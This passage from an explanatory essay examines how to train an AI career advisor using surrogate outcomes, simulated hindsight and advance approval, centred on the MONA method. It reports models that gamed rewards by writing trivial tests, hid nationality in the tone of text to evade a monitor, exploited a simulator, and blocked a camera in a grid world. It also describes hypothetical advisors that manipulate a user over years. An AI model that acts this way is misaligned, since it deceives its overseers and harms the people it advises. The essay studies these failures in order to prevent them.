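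Athey and colleagues also checked surrogacy directly. Three or fewer quarters of surrogates left a large effect of the program unexplained. They needed the nine-year results for this check, because surrogacy can't be tested without late outcomes for people in the experiment.

For career advice, surrogacy is the most doubtful of the three assumptions. The new advisor's plans might lead people to neglect their health or their former colleagues, and the damage might not affect their clients or savings within a year. In Athey and colleagues' bias formula, almost all of such a hidden effect becomes error when the surrogates are weak predictors of which advisor a person used. If the hidden damage cost people $3,000 a year by year ten, the estimated gain of $1,500 would really be a loss of $1,500.

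Tests in other fields are fairly encouraging. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*. An index based on 14 days of data led to the same statistical conclusion as the 63-day results about 95% of the time, but it missed at least a fifth of the changes that the 63-day results would have supported.

*Estimating long term treatment effects* tests the index on nine long-running trials in development economics. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, and the researchers found no sign that this bias depended on how well the surrogates predicted outcomes. That error matters little for a program with large effects, but it is about a third of the 0.16 standard deviations by which two career advisors might differ.

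### When the substitute improves and the outcome gets worse

In a well-known example from heart medicine, drugs that improved a surrogate measure increased deaths. Irregular heartbeats predicted cardiac death, so drugs that suppressed them seemed likely to save lives. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) describes a trial of three such drugs in heart attack survivors and gives the final results for two of them. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on those two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

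Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, the surrogate is positively associated with the outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, give three ways it can happen, and each could affect the accountant:

- The treatment harms the outcome by another route. The advisor tells her to charge very little, which brings in clients quickly but leaves her overworked and known for being cheap.
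- Something else causes both the surrogate and the outcome. Well-connected accountants win clients early and also do well later. If she spends her savings on advertising, she gets the clients without the connections.
- The treatment affects the surrogate and the outcome in different people. The advice brings more clients to people who would have prospered anyway, while people who badly need clients lose a few.

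Such reversals seem to be uncommon in online businesses. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, most of whom thought that short-run and long-run effects seldom have opposite signs. But the exceptions include changes to content quality, the closest of its examples to the quality of advice. When Facebook turned off its measures against clickbait and other low-quality content for some users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

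Optimizing for a surrogate can also make it stop predicting the outcome. One workshop participant gave the example of a company whose past experiments show that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. The company could raise the day-7 figure by sending a notification every seven days, without making anyone more likely to stay. Similarly, an advisor rewarded for client numbers after one year might learn to recommend whatever brings in clients by then, even if it doesn't help the business later.

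Still, surrogates have one clear advantage over foresight ratings. The advisor can't raise the number of clients just by impressing a rater, because real people have to hire the accountant. One-year results would also arrive in time to help train the advisor's successor. The main remaining danger is causal Goodhart, which a developer can reduce by checking at least some surrogates against long-run results. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment for this check.

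### What simulated hindsight depends on

A simulation avoids the wait. In the shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues, chatbots gave much better advice after training on ratings from simulated customers who had learned what they had bought. For the accountant, a world model would generate a description of her next ten years under the plan, and the rater would read it before scoring the plan. The model could also simulate those years a hundred times with the plan and a hundred times without it. If the simulations were realistic, this would average out luck and show how she would have fared without the plan.

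As in those experiments, the method depends on the simulator's errors being independent of what the advisor said. When they are independent, even a poor simulator can be useful. If simulated and real outcomes have a correlation of only 0.1, the best-scoring of 1,000 plans has an expected outcome 0.32 standard deviations above average under the normal model.

The condition was easy to meet for televisions, because the simulator didn't need the conversation. But a simulator of the accountant's next ten years has to include her actions, which depend on the plan. The developer could remove the persuasive prose and give the simulator only a list of actions. Confident wording would then no longer raise the score directly, but the simulator's errors could still depend on the actions. If it fails to predict that the tax authority will reject the tax scheme, it will overrate every plan that contains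 the scheme. Training could then teach the advisor to recommend the scheme, just as training on raters' scores could.

Long simulations leave more room for such errors, but Liang and colleagues prove that an estimate made in hindsight approaches the true long-run value as the observed period gets longer. If each year counts γ times as much as the year before, looking N years ahead leaves an error of at most γ^(N+1) of the possible range. With γ at 0.95, the bound is 90% of the range after one year and 57% after ten.

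This limit covers only what happens after the simulation ends and assumes that the simulation itself is accurate. But a mistake about the accountant's second year can affect every later year. At long horizons, more capable models already forecast some fast-growing quantities worse than weaker models do. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture complex causes and effects over a long period.

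A developer could check for learned errors by testing the optimized plans in a second simulator kept out of training. If the plans do well in the first simulator but badly in the second, the advisor has probably learned the first one's mistakes. The check would miss mistakes that both simulators make, and simulators that learned from similar text would probably share many.

### Outcomes that only look good

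Even if developers could see real outcomes immediately, an advisor rewarded for them might learn to make the accountant's future look good without making it good. Over ten years of weekly conversations, it could discourage her from seeing former colleagues and persuade her that a struggling practice was all she ever wanted. She might then rate that future 7 out of 7 in 2036, although a description of it would have horrified her in 2026.

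This problem came up around 2022 in discussions of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. One example was an advertisement that makes people obsessed with paperclips. They are delighted afterwards, so ratings in hindsight favor showing it, but someone who reads a prediction of its effects beforehand can see that something has gone wrong. Some researchers therefore defended approval in foresight. They discussed a version in which a model learns from real outcomes to predict an action's consequences, but people decide whether they want those consequences before anyone acts.

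Raters who give approval in foresight can still end up relying on hindsight. If a predicted future is very unfamiliar, the rater may only ask whether the accountant seems happy in it. That leaves the judgment to her future self, whom the advisor may have manipulated. The same can happen in a simulation if the rater sees the accountant's simulated satisfaction but not her working hours, debts and friendships. One suggestion in the ELK discussions was to proceed in short steps, with people judging only whether the coming year would leave them able to decide wisely about the year after.

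### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned approval in foresight into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA gives it credit only for

r₁ + A₁

Here r₁ is the immediate reward and A₁ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing the action's consequences.

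Suppose the advisor suggests that the accountant record only good news in her monthly reviews. The suggestion lowers the advisor's rating by 1 point that month but raises each of the next 20 monthly ratings by half a point. If later ratings count in full, ordinary training treats the suggestion as a gain of 9 points and encourages it. MONA treats it as a loss of 1 point, even if no rater realizes what the suggestion would do.

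Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. In one task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward if it passed those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had kept back. MONA produced lower measured rewards but better programs.

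In another task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to approve or reject the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

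The researchers then replaced the overseer's approval in the loan task with simulated hindsight. A fixed copy of the model decided whether to grant the loan, and that decision served as approval for the rewritten application. Even with MONA, the model quickly learned to signal nationality again, because the tone of the text also influenced the fixed copy. This is direct evidence that a model can learn to exploit the system that simulates its outcomes.

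A third experiment varied how noisy the overseer's foresight was. An agent in a simple grid world had to push one box into a hole, but it could earn extra reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. With noisier foresight, the agent needed to plan more steps ahead to do the task well, but this also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, there were some planning horizons at which the agent did well without blocking the camera.

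These experiments differ greatly from career advice. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers had told the programming model to write incorrect solutions at first so that training could improve it. Still, the experiments show that ordinary training can lead a model to learn a hidden multi-step strategy, and that removing credit for later rewards can prevent it.

### The cost of relying on foresight

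MONA can prevent an AI from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and recognized its brilliance only after the game. An overseer judging moves in advance would probably not have approved it. An advisor trained with MONA would likewise have little reason to propose an excellent career plan whose merits no rater could see. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, because they thought the risks from those systems were still limited.

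MONA also doesn't solve the accountant's original problem. A ten-year plan given in a single answer is one step, so training with MONA would amount to training on ordinary foresight ratings. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an AI trained this way still has an incentive to make the overseer believe that an action will turn out well. They argue that, for future superhuman models, keeping foresight ratings and reducing such persuasion with better oversight would be safer than using hindsight ratings.

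They also rank sources of approval by safety and generally expect sources that depend more on outcomes to be less safe. The next table applies a shortened version of their ranking to the accountant, safest first.

| Source of approval | What the rater would use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's own way of completing the task | Whether the step would help her carry out a plan of her own | Rules out plans she couldn't carry out herself |
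| The overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be | A foresight rating | Weak predictions and persuasion |
| A stronger predictor | A forecasting model or prediction market | May reward a hidden trick without revealing it |
| Simulated outcomes | A simulated 2036 | The advisor can learn the simulator's errors |
| Real outcomes | What happens by 2036 | Delay, luck and long-range manipulation |

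The choice is between an advisor trained on foresight ratings, which is limited by how weakly those ratings predict outcomes, and one trained on outcomes, which may learn to manipulate people over many years. Suppose the system gives the accountant the best-rated of 100 plans. If foresight ratings correlate with outcomes at r = 0.2, her expected outcome is 0.50 standard deviations above average. Suppose training on outcomes would raise r to 0.6 and her expected outcome to 1.50, but might instead produce a manipulative advisor that leaves her 3 standard deviations below average. Foresight ratings are the better choice if the chance of manipulation is above about 22%. If better raters raised the r of foresight ratings to 0.4, that threshold would fall to about 11%.

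The chance of manipulation also depends on how the accountant uses the advisor. An advisor that writes a single plan has little opportunity to influence what she believes over ten years, so outcome-based training is less dangerous. An advisor that talks to her every week has far more opportunity, so MONA's restriction is more valuable.

A developer could also train a separate forecasting model on outcomes and reward the advisor only for a rater's advance approval of its plans. The rater would read the model's predictions of the accountant's income, hours and debts before scoring the plan. Because the advisor's reward wouldn't depend on what later happened to her, training would give it no incentive to manipulate her future reports. The advisor could still learn which plans the forecasting model overrates, and the model's ten-year predictions might be little better than the rater's.
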